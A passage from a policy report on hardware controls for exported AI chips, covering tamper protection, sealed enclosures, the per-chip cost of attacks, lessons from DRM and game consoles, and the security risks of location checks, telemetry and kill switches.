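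An owner needs a copy of the device key to fake a chip's location, but to get around licensing, the owner only needs a way to stop the chip from enforcing the licence.

Nvidia built the H100's security features for cloud computing, where customers share machines. Ansari quotes RAND's finding that the features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

### Tamper evidence, resistance and response

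Engineers tend to avoid the term "tamper-proof" and talk instead about more modest protections. They regard "tamper-proof" as merely an aspiration, according to Smith's encyclopedia entry *Tamper Evidence* (2011).

**Tamper evidence** shows afterwards that someone has interfered with a device, but doesn't stop them. The foil under a coffee jar's lid works this way, as do the numbered seals that makers of security equipment put across the joints of a case. Smith warns that seals are often easy to defeat, and they are useful only if someone inspects them.

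**Tamper resistance** makes a device difficult to interfere with. A strong case or hard coating, for example, makes the circuits inside harder to reach. Banks keep cryptographic keys in hardware security modules, which NIST's *Hardware Security Module (HSM)* defines as tamper-evident and intrusion-resistant.

**Tamper response** makes a device react when it detects interference. Some cases for transporting cash, for example, stain the banknotes with dye if a robber forces the case open. According to Thales' *Tamper Events*, one of the company's security modules halts if someone opens its chassis or removes its card, and the customer can also set it to decommission itself. A bank wants this feature because it protects the bank's own keys. The owner of a smuggled AI chip would want to disable the feature, so the chip would have to prevent its owner from changing that setting.

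Tamper evidence may be enough for a treaty under which inspectors regularly visit data centres. It doesn't help with a smuggled H100 in Shenzhen, because no American inspector will examine the chip. Only tamper resistance and tamper response could stop its owner from using it.

### What the H100's certificate covers

The US standard FIPS 140-3 offers a way to measure these protections. It sets four security levels for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and manages keys. The physical requirements below come from AMD's *Physical Security* (2024) and a summary by the testing company atsec (2019).

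| Level | Main physical requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade components |
| 2 | Signs of tampering, and a covering that hides the internal workings |
| 3 | A strong enclosure or coating that resists probing, and a response if someone opens a cover or door |
| 4 | Detection and response around the whole enclosure, and protection when someone forces the module outside its normal operating conditions |

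The H100 has a Level 2 certificate, number 5446, according to *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* by Corsec, which helped Nvidia obtain it. The dates of certificates with nearby numbers in atsec's *Cryptographic Testing* suggest that it was issued between 28 July and 5 August 2026.

At Level 2, tampering with the module should leave visible signs, but the chip does not have to detect being opened or erase its keys in response. A module can exceed its overall level in some areas, so the H100's physical protection may be stronger than its overall level requires. Nvidia is also seeking certification for a newer module, Vera, which entered review in September 2026, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*.

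A higher security level wouldn't guarantee that a chip could resist its owner either. NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019) gives hackers, political activists and economic competitors as examples of attackers, and states that meeting the standard does not guarantee that a module is secure. It makes the module's operator responsible for ensuring that the protection is sufficient, but the operator of a smuggled chip is the attacker.

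SC Media reports that researchers with physical access have compromised attestation in widely used server products from Intel and AMD, which also affects Nvidia's confidential computing. Intel (2025) says its protections do not cover physical attacks of this kind. AMD takes the same position and said in its security bulletin of 28 October 2025 that it did not plan any mitigations. But another AMD bulletin lists fixes released that December for a different problem that also required physical access.

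The companies' position makes sense for cloud computing, where the operator can lock the building and fire a technician who opens a server. But export controls have to work even when whoever controls the building wants to defeat them.

### An AI chip in a sealed enclosure

The flexHEG, the treaty design that seals an AI chip and a second processor in one enclosure, assumes that the owner may be hostile. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how engineers might build it.

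In their preferred arrangement, all data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip pass through the second processor, which they call the guarantee processor. It can therefore block forbidden work without relying on the AI chip's own reports. The guarantee processor could be a new component or a modified version of the network card that already connects a server to the rest of the cluster.

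When sensors detect an attempt to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys. It could also permanently disable the AI chip, for example by overloading the chip's circuits. A battery keeps the sensors running while the device is unplugged.

Petrie and Aarne describe several problems that engineers still have to solve.

**Cooling.** A B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, about as much as a small electric heater. If the enclosure's wall sits between the chip and its cooler, the wall has to be very thin and conduct heat well. If the enclosure also contains the cooler, air or liquid has to pass through the wall, and every opening is a possible way in for an attacker. One solution is to circulate liquid inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second liquid at the wall.

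**Repair.** Technicians cannot replace a broken chip if opening the enclosure destroys everything inside. Larger enclosures are easier to design but more likely to contain a failed chip. If 5% of chips fail each year, an enclosure with one chip has a 5% chance of a failure during the year, while one with 72 chips has a 97% chance and would have about 18 failures in five years. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips. At that failure rate, a sealed rack would need about a quarter more chips to cover five years of failures.

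Smaller enclosures require more encryption because more data leaves them. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the fast links between H100s would take about 3% of a chip's computing power, and that if the memory were also outside the enclosure, encrypting its traffic would take about 11%.

A chip might disable itself by mistake if a courier drops its crate or a sensor fails. Petrie and Aarne say that false alarms should be rare but do not give an acceptable rate. If one chip in 1,000 failed this way each year, a company with 100,000 chips would lose 100 of them annually. Making the sensors less sensitive would reduce these losses but also make an attack easier.

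**Trust in the supply chain.** Someone could divert chips before a factory adds the enclosure, or hide a flaw in the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the processor's design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen units. Another option is to use three processors from different manufacturers and follow the majority if they disagree. Putting the guarantee processor on the same piece of silicon as the AI chip would make it harder to divert chips without one, but would require the chipmaker's help.

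Petrie and Aarne guess that buyers might normally accept a price increase of 1–2% for an enclosure, or 5% if regulations required it and 20% if there was high-level support. On a $550,000 server, that range is $5,500 to $110,000. They do not estimate the price of the enclosure itself, so the actual cost could be higher.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the hardware to all leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for the most advanced AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. An enclosure added to existing chips could arrive sooner. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years. According to Petrie and colleagues, the first systems might rely heavily on locks, seals and cameras, which would suit a cooperative data centre but would not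 restrain a smuggler.

Petrie's other design spreads thousands of licensing circuits across the chip. It avoids some of these problems because it does not need an enclosure. But each circuit has only about 40,000 transistors, and Ansari doubts that this leaves enough room for protection against physical attacks. An enclosure puts the protection in one place, although an attacker then has only one barrier to defeat.

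### The cost of defeating each chip

A defence can be worthwhile even if someone could eventually defeat it. According to NIST, the main goal of security design is to make any attack cost more than the attacker could gain. A defence therefore deters chip smuggling when defeating it costs more per chip than the black-market premium, which is the difference between the chip's price in China and its price in the United States.

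At early December prices, the $2.45 million premium on a B300 server came to about $306,000 for each of its eight chips. In April, the premium was about $31,000 to $56,000 per chip. A defence that would have deterred smugglers in the spring could have failed by the winter. Designers have to choose the protection years before they know the premium, and an effective control might raise that premium.

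The cost of an attack also depends on how much of the work the attacker has to repeat. If every chip contains the same secret, anyone who obtains it can use it on all of them, but if each chip has its own, the attacker has to repeat the extraction for every chip. In the invented example below, developing an attack costs $20 million and extracting a secret from one chip costs $60,000. The table leaves out the extraction cost for a shared secret because the attacker pays it only once.

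| Chips defeated | Cost per chip, shared secret | Cost per chip, unique secrets |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $200,000 | $260,000 |
| 1,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| 10,000 | $2,000 | $62,000 |
| 100,000 | $200 | $60,200 |

At a premium of $50,000, a shared secret would not deter a smuggler who expected to sell more than 400 chips. Unique secrets would deter smugglers operating at any scale, because defeating them would cost at least $60,000 per chip. At December's premium of $306,000, however, even unique secrets would not deter anyone who could sell more than about 80 chips, although defeating them would still use up about a fifth of the premium on each chip.

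Tamper response can raise the cost further by destroying chips during failed attempts. Suppose each attempt costs $60,000 and one in four succeeds. Each success then takes four attempts on average, which cost $240,000 and destroy three chips. At $70,000 per chip, the total is $450,000 per success, well above December's premium. If half the attempts succeeded, the total would fall to $190,000, and smuggling would be profitable again.

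Giving each chip its own secret key also limits the damage if a key is stolen. If a copied key appeared in two places at once, the verifier could stop accepting it without affecting other chips. If all chips shared one key, cancelling it would cut off every lawful owner too.

Some designs depend on firmware that is a secret shared by many chips. Opening a chip's enclosure could trigger it to erase the key to the chip's encrypted firmware, leaving the chip unable to start. But Petrie and Aarne point out that attackers would need only one working copy of the firmware to revive all their chips, and a single dishonest employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

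The cost test applies mainly to controls that limit what a chip can do, since an owner can escape a location check just by disconnecting the chip. Stealing the device key is worthwhile only for someone who wants the chip to appear to be in Johor.

### When the owner is a state

A government that wants chips for its military or intelligence services may not care about the premium. In the example above, defeating the controls on 10,000 chips that each have a unique secret would cost $620 million, which a large state could afford. Petrie and Aarne think states could probably break into the best enclosures now available, though they find the cost per device hard to estimate. On this view, hardware controls would stop only the less important buyers.

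Ansari replies that defeating one chip is different from defeating thousands. Attacks that require specialists to work on each chip are hard to scale up, even for a state. If ten laboratories could each defeat five chips a week, 10,000 chips would take 200 weeks, or nearly four years. By then, the chips would probably be too old for the most advanced AI development. A hundred such laboratories could finish in 20 weeks, but they would need many more specialists and much more equipment, and the work would be harder to keep secret.

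The chance of discovery matters most under a treaty. Each device could regularly send a signal that its enclosure was intact, and inspectors could examine any device that stopped sending it. A state might open one enclosure without leaving a trace, but opening thousands would be much riskier. Ansari therefore argues that, as in nuclear inspections, tampering by states needs to be detectable rather than impossible. This is little help with smuggled chips, since the state holding them would not invite inspectors.

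The argument from scale fails if a single flaw affects every chip. Ansari thinks a more serious threat is that a state might compromise the design or manufacture of a whole production run. A mistake in the chip's security code could have the same effect without sabotage. Game consoles provide decades of evidence about how manufacturers cope with such mistakes.

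## What copy protection and game consoles show

Film studios and console makers have spent decades trying to control devices that other people own, and most of their locks eventually failed. Sceptics often infer that controls on AI chips will fail too. The technical comparison with digital rights management (DRM) is reasonable. Rohlf (2024) calls licensing for AI chips conceptually very similar to DRM, and Vipra, in *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, groups such licensing with protection measures like paywalls and time-limited film rentals.

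On-chip controls have hardly any track record, so people argue by comparison. Controls that enforce rules were still largely policy proposals in July 2026, according to *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026).

| System | What the lock restricted | How long it held | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DVD encryption (1996) | Copying films from discs | About 3 years | Leaked shared secret, weak design |
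| HDCP (2000) | Copying video on its way to a screen | About 10 years | Design error that exposed a master key |
| PlayStation 3 (2006) | Running unapproved programs | About 4 years | Maker's mistake in signing programs |
| Nintendo Switch (2017) | Running unapproved programs | About 1 year | Flaw in permanent start-up code |
| Xbox One (2013) | Running unapproved programs | About 12 years | Attack with physical access |
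| Nvidia's mining limit (2021) | Mining cryptocurrency at full speed | About 3 weeks, then about a year | Maker's mistake, then public unlocking |

These cases are useful for comparing the ways locks fail and what each maker could do afterwards. They can't show how often locks fail in general, since they are famous partly because their locks failed.

### Secrets that every device shares

The studios encrypted the films on DVDs, and the industry gave each player manufacturer keys to decrypt them. Any licensed player had to play any disc, so the protection of every film depended on the least careful manufacturer. In 1999 programmers obtained a key from a badly protected software player, and the encryption was weak enough that the other keys soon followed. Free copying programs spread across the internet. The studios couldn't switch to better encryption without making millions of players useless,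 so they kept selling discs with the broken encryption. For Blu-ray, the industry chose a system in which new discs can exclude a player whose keys have leaked.

Intel's High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) encrypts video sent from a player to a screen. Each device has its own keys, and the industry can blacklist any that leak. But all these keys came from one master key, and in September 2010 someone published it. Anyone who had it could make new device keys faster than the industry could blacklist them. Intel confirmed that the master key was genuine and threatened legal action against anyone who built equipment with it. Later versions of HDCP use different cryptography. The leak did the studios little extra harm, because people who wanted to copy films were already copying them from discs.

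If each AI chip has its own device key, a stolen key exposes only that chip, which avoids the DVD problem. But losing the key Nvidia uses to sign firmware, or the key an issuer would use to sign licences, would be as dangerous as losing the HDCP master key. Petrie warns that an attacker might not need to steal the firmware key, because someone working for the manufacturer could create a modified version of the firmware or add a hidden flaw.

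HDCP also failed to prevent copying while it was still secure, because the same films were available by an easier route. Rohlf similarly expects buyers to choose powerful chips that lack the control, if any are available.

### Mistakes that updates can and cannot repair

The PlayStation 3 ran only programs that Sony had signed, using the same kind of digital signature that on-chip proposals rely on. For its first few years, Sony also let owners install the Linux operating system, so hobbyists who wanted to run their own programs had less reason to attack the console. Sony removed that option in the spring of 2010 after a hacker, George Hotz, had used it in an attack. That December a group of hackers announced that a mistake in how Sony produced its signatures had exposed the private key, though the mathematics behind the signatures was sound.

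Sony issued an update with new keys and sued Hotz, who had published one of the old ones. They settled in 2011. The update protected new games but had no effect on consoles whose owners refused to install it. Sony also couldn't cancel the old keys, because every game it had already sold depended on them.

Nintendo could not repair a security flaw in its Switch console, even for owners who were willing to update. When the console is switched on, its Nvidia chip, the Tegra X1, first runs a short program that the factory fixed permanently in the silicon. This start-up code checks the next program, which checks the one after it, so a flaw in the start-up code undermines every later check. Hackers published such a flaw in 2018. As *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021) explains, neither Nintendo nor Nvidia could change the code after production. Nintendo put corrected chips in later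 consoles, but it had already sold nearly 18 million by the end of March 2018.

Designers make start-up code permanent so that attackers can't replace it, but this also prevents the designers from changing it later. The same problem applies to AI chips. If Nvidia found a serious flaw in the permanent code of its Blackwell chips, it could fix the flaw only in chips it had not yet made. It can reduce this risk by keeping that code short, testing it heavily, and leaving everything else to firmware that it can update.

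Updatable firmware has the opposite weakness, because the owner can refuse an update that fixes a flaw. Petrie points out that a chip may keep accepting a flawed version of its firmware indefinitely if nobody has installed a newer version and set the chip to reject the old one. The holder of a smuggled chip would look for the flawed version and keep it installed.

CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) suggests using licences to force owners to update their chips' firmware. If a chip needs a new licence every few weeks, the issuer can require current firmware before granting one. This should work for most flaws, but not for a flaw in the licence check itself, because someone who can run the chip without a licence would not need a new one.

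### The Xbox One's record

Microsoft released the Xbox One in November 2013. People eventually modified the other consoles of its era but left the Xbox One largely untouched, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*. Pure Xbox (2026) reports that Microsoft had learned from its earlier consoles and that its security engineer Tony Chen gave a public talk on the improvements in 2019.

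The record ended in March 2026, when the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen demonstrated a hardware attack on the original model's start-up code at the RE//verse conference. TechSpot describes it as the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware defences. Microsoft can't repair the consoles it has sold, but the attack requires difficult physical work on each one. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* reports that nobody can replicate it on a mass scale.

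The Xbox One's lock held for more than five years after Microsoft stopped making the console. Most designers of such locks hope only that the lock will outlast the product. AI chips lose much of their value within a few years, so a control that held for 12 years would be more than good enough.

The Xbox One's protection lasted partly because fewer skilled people had a reason to attack it. Microsoft let owners run their own programs in a separate developer mode, and many of the console's games were also sold for PCs. The 12 years are also the time until someone published an attack. Console hackers usually want credit for their work, whereas a smuggler or an intelligence service would keep quiet, and the maker might not learn for years that its protection had failed.

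Apple's Secure Enclave, the security module in iPhones, is another relative success. CNAS calls it highly reliable, and Rohlf agrees that it has largely withstood attack in recent years. But Rohlf doubts that its record is a good guide to export controls, because an adversary trying to defeat them would invest far more than anyone trying to unlock a phone.

### Online bans

Console makers often had more success with bans from their online services, which did not depend on the console's defences. In November 2009 Microsoft cut off modified Xbox 360s, as many as a million of them according to press reports. Sony threatened owners of modified PlayStation 3s with permanent bans in 2011, and Nintendo has banned Switches whose flaw it could not repair.

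The owner of a hacked console may control the whole device but not the maker's servers. When the console connects, it identifies itself, and the server can refuse to let it join a game. A banned console still plays games offline, but it loses much of its value for someone who bought it to play with friends. Many owners decided that pirated games were not worth the risk.

The owner of a smuggled AI chip has no equivalent service to lose, because the chip can work offline. Nvidia could refuse to give software updates to owners of smuggled chips, but one registered customer could download an update and pass on copies. CUDA, the Nvidia software that many AI programs depend on, is free to download.

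Refusing to license an AI chip is much like banning a console online, except that the computing power being withheld is still inside the chip. The games Microsoft withholds from a banned console run on Microsoft's servers, but only a local check prevents the owner of an AI chip from using it when the issuer refuses a licence. An owner who defeats that check regains the chip's full computing power.

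A company that rents out chips is in a position much closer to that of the console makers. When it ends a contract, it cuts off the customer's access to computing power. The customer's engineers can't prevent this, however skilled they are, because the customer never had the chips.

### What anti-circumvention law added

In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 makes it illegal to bypass a technical lock on copyrighted work or to distribute tools for doing so, with some exceptions. The European Union adopted similar rules in 2001. These laws did much more to stop businesses than to stop the spread of information.

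In 2000 a federal judge in New York ordered the hacker magazine *2600* to take down a DVD-copying program. Many other sites kept it, and in 2003 Norwegian courts acquitted Jon Lech Johansen, who had helped write it as a teenager. But 321 Studios, an American company that sold DVD-copying software openly, closed in 2004 after courts ordered it to stop. People could still copy DVDs if they looked for the software, but a large company could no longer sell them an easy way to do it.

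Prosecutors also used the law against Team Xecuter, a group that sold devices for running pirated games on the Switch and other consoles. In February 2022 a court in Seattle sentenced one member, Gary Bowser, to 40 months in prison. A co-defendant from Shenzhen remained beyond the court's reach.

The same split would probably appear with AI chips. A cloud company with American offices and customers has too much to lose by disabling a legally required control, but a repair shop in Shenzhen does not.

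The 1998 law may not fit AI chips well, because Congress wrote it to protect copyright. In 2004 an appeals court ruled against the printer maker Lexmark, which had tried to use the law to keep a rival's chips out of toner cartridges. Congress might need to pass a separate law to punish people for disabling an export control.

The law can also discourage people from reporting flaws. In 2001 the Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson said he had broken HDCP but would not publish the details for fear of prosecution or lawsuits in the United States. Other researchers published a warning that year, nine years before the master key appeared. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) recommends a public prize for finding vulnerabilities in the existing security features of AI chips. This would give researchers a reason to report a flaw to the manufacturer before a smuggler finds it.

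### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

The closest precedent for a restricted AI chip is an Nvidia product. During the cryptocurrency boom of 2020 and 2021, miners bought so many graphics cards that gamers struggled to find any. Miners compete for newly issued coins by doing vast numbers of calculations, and gaming cards were good at the kind that Ethereum, one of the largest cryptocurrencies, then used.

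In February 2021 Nvidia released the RTX 3060, a gaming card with a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and halved its speed without slowing games. Nvidia also introduced a separate line of cards for miners, so it had a commercial reason to keep miners from buying the gaming cards. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* describes the limiter as essentially a DRM system.

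Nvidia said the GeForce RTX 3060 would have a secure handshake between the chip, its firmware and the driver, which is the software that lets a computer use the card. Owners would not be able to restore full Ethereum mining speed by reinstalling an older driver, according to XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked*. About three weeks after the launch, Nvidia itself released a newer driver that lifted the limit.

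The driver was for developers and "inadvertently included code used for internal development", Nvidia told TechRadar (*Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?*). Nvidia withdrew it, but many other sites already had copies, according to HotHardware (*NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*). Nobody had to defeat the handshake, because the driver came from Nvidia and the card accepted it. Nvidia made the RTX 3060s it shipped from mid-May require a later driver, but owners of earlier cards could keep using the withdrawn one.

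A similar accident with AI chips could do much more damage. Nvidia's engineers would need test versions of the firmware that ran without a licence, and if one leaked with a valid signature, it would remove the restriction from every chip that accepted it. Separate signing keys for test chips would reduce this risk but not eliminate it, because internal code could still end up in a release, as it did in the mining accident.

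In May 2021 Nvidia extended the limit to most of its other new gaming cards under the name Lite Hash Rate. The company said it wanted to get "more GeForce cards at better prices into the hands of gamers" (PC Gamer, *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*). Miners soon had programs that restored up to 70% of the normal rate, and others that used the remaining 30% to mine a second currency at the same time (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*).

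The limit also attracted criminals. In February 2022 an extortion group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network, stole company data and demanded that Nvidia remove the limit. That spring, a program that supposedly unlocked the cards turned out to be malware, according to TechSpot's report *Nvidia's LHR limiter has been bypassed, enabling full mining performance*.

On 7 May 2022, the mining company NiceHash announced software that restored full speed to some of the cards. Several outlets tested it and confirmed that it worked. Nvidia had put a revised limit on two models released that year, but NiceHash soon recovered 90% of their speed, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*. Any owner could install the software, so nobody had to repeat the work of breaking the limit for each card.

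The limit still lasted for most of the time it was needed. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, about 16 months after Nvidia extended the limit to its other cards. For roughly 12 of those months, miners could not mine Ethereum at full speed on those cards. If delay had been the only goal, the limit would count as a partial success.

But the limit did not end the shortage. TechPowerUp attributes the recovery to the crash in cryptocurrency prices and Ethereum's change, after which miners began selling large numbers of used cards. According to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022), graphics card prices had already been falling since at least the start of 2022, while the limit was still partly working. The limit may have made the shortage less severe, but price data can't separate that effect from the much larger swings in demand.

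A likely reason the effect was small is that miners could still profit from limited cards. Suppose a $500 card earned $5 a day from mining after electricity. It would pay for itself in 100 days, or in 200 if the limit halved its earnings. At 70% of full speed, it would take about 143 days. Miners who expected high prices to last would still buy the limited card. They could also buy older cards, which had no limit.

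A firmware licence that stopped an AI chip completely would be a much stronger deterrent than one that halved its speed. But a smuggler would not need to restore the chip's full performance. A B300 running at 70% of its speed would still be faster than an A100, for which Chinese buyers already pay high prices. O'Gara and colleagues say that researchers need to learn more about how owners might get round speed limits on current chips and how to resist such attempts.

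Nvidia left the mining limit out of its next generation of gaming cards but kept another restriction, which is closer to the cluster limits proposed for AI chips. Its drivers prevented RTX 4090s from exchanging data directly with each other, although the hardware could do it. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) reports that a start-up, Tiny Corp., released drivers in 2024 that removed the restriction. The start-up's founder is George Hotz, whom Sony had sued over the PlayStation 3. Nvidia had imposed the limit to separate its gaming cards from its data-centre products, not to enforce export controls, so it had no reason to make the limit withstand a government. The case is still good evidence that a cluster limit needs support in the hardware.

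### Does the comparison hold?

The argument from DRM against on-chip controls has three premises, none of them entirely right: that locks on devices in their owners' hands always fail, that on-chip controls are the same kind of lock, and that a lock that fails is useless.

The first claim is nearly true over a long enough period, but few designers need a lock to last forever. Publishers of PC games pay for copy protection that they expect hackers to defeat, because a large share of sales comes in the first weeks. Delay also has some value for export controls. A chip that is unusable for its first three years is much less valuable once unlocked, because its owner could by then be competing against companies with newer hardware.

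The second premise is fair as far as the technology goes. Licensing is closely related to secure boot, the signature check on firmware that consoles, phones and AI chips all use. But the products and the people who hold them differ, and several of those differences favour the defender.

AI chips cost far more than consoles, so the manufacturer can spend more on protecting each one. One per cent of the price is about $690 for each chip in a B300 server, compared with $5 for a $500 console. Nvidia also sells far fewer AI chips than Nintendo sells consoles, which makes it more practical to give each chip its own keys, record who owns it and inspect a sample.

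Large AI models need many chips working together, so an unreliable unlock is less useful for them. If modified firmware made a chip crash once every 1,000 days on average, the owner of one server would hardly notice, but a cluster of 10,000 such chips would have about ten crashes a day. Operators already save their work regularly because ordinary hardware fails, so the extra crashes would slow training rather than prevent it.

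Nvidia also changes its designs every year or two, while a console stays much the same for most of a decade. A flaw in one generation of AI chips may not exist in the next. New AI programs often need recent Nvidia software, so an owner who had to stay on old firmware would gradually lose access to improvements. But the pressure to update is weaker in China, where engineers already repair Nvidia chips without the company's support and could maintain older software too.

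The attackers are also different. Most console hackers were hobbyists, students or small groups selling pirated games, whereas the holder of an AI chip may be a company or state that has its own laboratories and is beyond the reach of US law. Rohlf advises designers to assume that a state will try to obtain the source code and the computers of the engineers who wrote it. The hacking group Lapsus$ stole data from Nvidia in 2022 without a state's resources.

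Defeating the controls on an AI chip would also be worth far more than hacking a console. An owner who hacked a console and pirated 20 games at $60 each would save $1,200. The early December premium on a B300 chip was about $306,000, roughly 250 times that.

This makes the Xbox One a less reassuring example for designers. If an attack took two days of a technician's time for each device, at $1,000 a day, few people would spend $2,000 to unlock an old console. A smuggler would pay that for an AI chip, because it is less than 1% of the premium. An attack too laborious to matter for consoles could therefore be routine for AI chips, unless the design also destroys chips during failed attempts or makes the work much more expensive.

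The third premise, that a lock is useless once someone has defeated it, comes from the film business. A studio needs to stop every copy, because the first person to unlock a film can share it worldwide at almost no cost. Nobody can copy a B300, so unlocking a smuggled one adds only one working chip in China, and the next has to be bought, smuggled and unlocked separately. An export official would therefore consider a control that kept four out of five smuggled chips from working a considerable success, even though a film studio would consider that rate a failure.

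Instructions and software can be copied, though, and the mining limit failed because of software that anyone could install. An AI chip's controls could therefore fail as widely as a film's copy protection, depending on how they are broken. A leaked signing key could unlock every chip of that design almost at once, while an attack like the one on the Xbox One unlocks only the chip that is physically tampered with.

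Vipra also predicts that on-chip controls will miss their goals, but for a reason unrelated to DRM. The controls would give targeted countries a stronger incentive to build their own chips. If they succeeded, even unbreakable controls on American chips would no longer serve their purpose.

The history of DRM casts the most doubt on the quickest way to restrict AI chips, which is to add a licence to existing models through a firmware update. The mining limit was a similar product from the same company, and the people who defeated it had much less money and expertise than a large state. A new chip with unique keys and a hardware lock has better precedents, but no console maker has tested one against an opponent with a national laboratory. This history is a poor guide to location checks, because a smuggler can escape them without breaking any lock.

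## Do built-in controls create new risks?

The security risk of a built-in control depends mostly on what it lets outsiders do. A chip that only signs replies to location challenges gives them very little access, far less than a chip they can disable remotely. Much of the criticism of the Chip Security Act concerns remote disabling, which the bill does not require. Foreign customers might still avoid chips they believe Washington can track or disable, even if they are wrong.

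### Three kinds of access

| Function | What outsiders gain | Who could abuse it | What an error would do | What a stolen signing key would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed reply to a location challenge | A chip's identity and rough location | Whoever runs or hacks the landmark servers | Raise a false alert while the chip keeps working | Let the thief fake the location of the chip whose key it is |
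| Continuous telemetry | A record of how hard the chips are working | The monitoring company's staff, hackers, or a government that demands the data | Raise a false alert, or crash servers if an update is faulty | Let the thief pass off malicious software as an update |
| Remote disabling | The power to stop the chips | A government, a dishonest employee or an extortionist | Shut down a lawful data centre | Let the thief stop every chip that obeys the key |

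A location challenge is a random number, and the reply is a signature. Neither contains the customer's data, and the landmark cannot use the exchange to send commands to the chip. The weak point is the program on the server that relays the messages. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warns that a security mechanism could become an entry point for an attack, and a mistake in this program could create one. Designers can reduce the risk by keeping the program small and giving it few privileges.

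Telemetry needs a larger program that runs all the time. Suppose its readings show 8,000 chips in Jakarta going from light use to nearly full power and staying there for ten weeks. A competitor who saw those readings could guess that the customer was training a large model and when the training ended.

Attackers have used monitoring software to break into networks before. In 2020 Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update to Orion, a network-monitoring program made by the American company SolarWinds. The update had the company's valid digital signature, and up to 18,000 customers installed it.

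Accidents can also do great harm. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals. The update could do this because CrowdStrike's software had deep access to its customers' machines. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is less risky because its program cannot change a server's settings.

The effect of a stolen key depends on how remote disabling is designed. A thief with the key to an "off" command could threaten to stop every chip and demand a ransom. A stolen licensing key would help smugglers but could not be used to stop anyone's chips. Replacing the stolen key would put lawful owners at risk, though, because chips that did not get the new one in time would stop. Attackers could also stop chips by keeping the issuer offline until licences ran out.

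In 2022, the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network and stole two code-signing certificates, which criminals used to make malware look like Nvidia software. The stolen certificates were not the keys to Nvidia's GPU firmware. Nvidia has to protect those keys whether or not Congress requires location checks. A location check can use the device keys already in the chips, but licensing or an "off" command would add another key that thieves could target.

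### The argument over kill switches

Nvidia argues that the law rightly requires companies to fix vulnerabilities, not create them. When researchers discovered Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors, governments and industry moved quickly to remove the danger. Nvidia says a kill switch would be a permanent flaw that customers could not fix. It also says that secure systems have several layers of protection so that no single failure can shut them down, and that a remote "off" command would bypass those layers.

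This is a strong argument against remote disabling but a weak one against location checks, which cannot disable a chip. Nvidia used to accept only optional monitoring, but it now requires neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Bloomberg's view that this is a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls. Nvidia can still consistently oppose kill switches, but it would now struggle to argue that compulsory location reporting is a backdoor.

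The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warns that attackers could make all American-made chips useless, and that people could die if a hospital or power grid had no backup. Such an attack would require a way to disable chips on a huge scale, which a location check does not provide.

In reply, the CAIS Action Fund cites a clause stating that the bill does not require mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip. The clause lists kill switches and geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. This is a good answer to the claim that the bill requires a kill switch, but not to worries about later laws.

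Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, plans to propose stricter legislation in 2027. Owners would need licences to operate advanced GPUs, and a chip would have to show that it was licensed before it could connect, according to Newsroom America. In 2025 some policy experts worried that location tracking could lead to more intrusive controls, Export Compliance Daily reported in *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips*. Foster's plan suggests that they had reason to worry, though Congress would have to vote on it separately.

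### The Clipper chip

Both sides cite the Clipper chip, the National Security Agency's encryption device from 1993. The government would split a copy of each chip's key between two agencies, and investigators with legal authority could combine the halves to listen in. Each transmission included a "Law Enforcement Access Field", a block of data that investigators needed to find the right key.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a serious flaw in this arrangement: users could keep the encryption while preventing the government from listening. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law wrongly says that the flaw allowed unauthorised access through the backdoor. The flaw is better evidence that owners can escape a built-in control than that such a control exposes them to criminals. Only one commercial phone used the chip, and political support for it collapsed.

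The CAIS Action Fund argues that a location check differs from the Clipper chip, which needed new hardware, relied on secret algorithms and gave the government access to private conversations. A location check could be a software update that works openly and never reads the customer's data. But these differences do not all apply to licensing. The strongest licensing designs need new hardware, and the customer's chips would depend on a key held by an outside organisation.

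The CAIS Action Fund also says the bill forbids backdoors like Clipper's. But the clause it quotes covers functions that hinder a chip, not functions that secretly read data.

Clipper's commercial failure is weak evidence that tracking would drive away Nvidia's customers. Using Clipper was voluntary, and buyers could get encryption without it. An AI company that wants to avoid Nvidia's controls has fewer alternatives with comparable performance.

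### China's reaction

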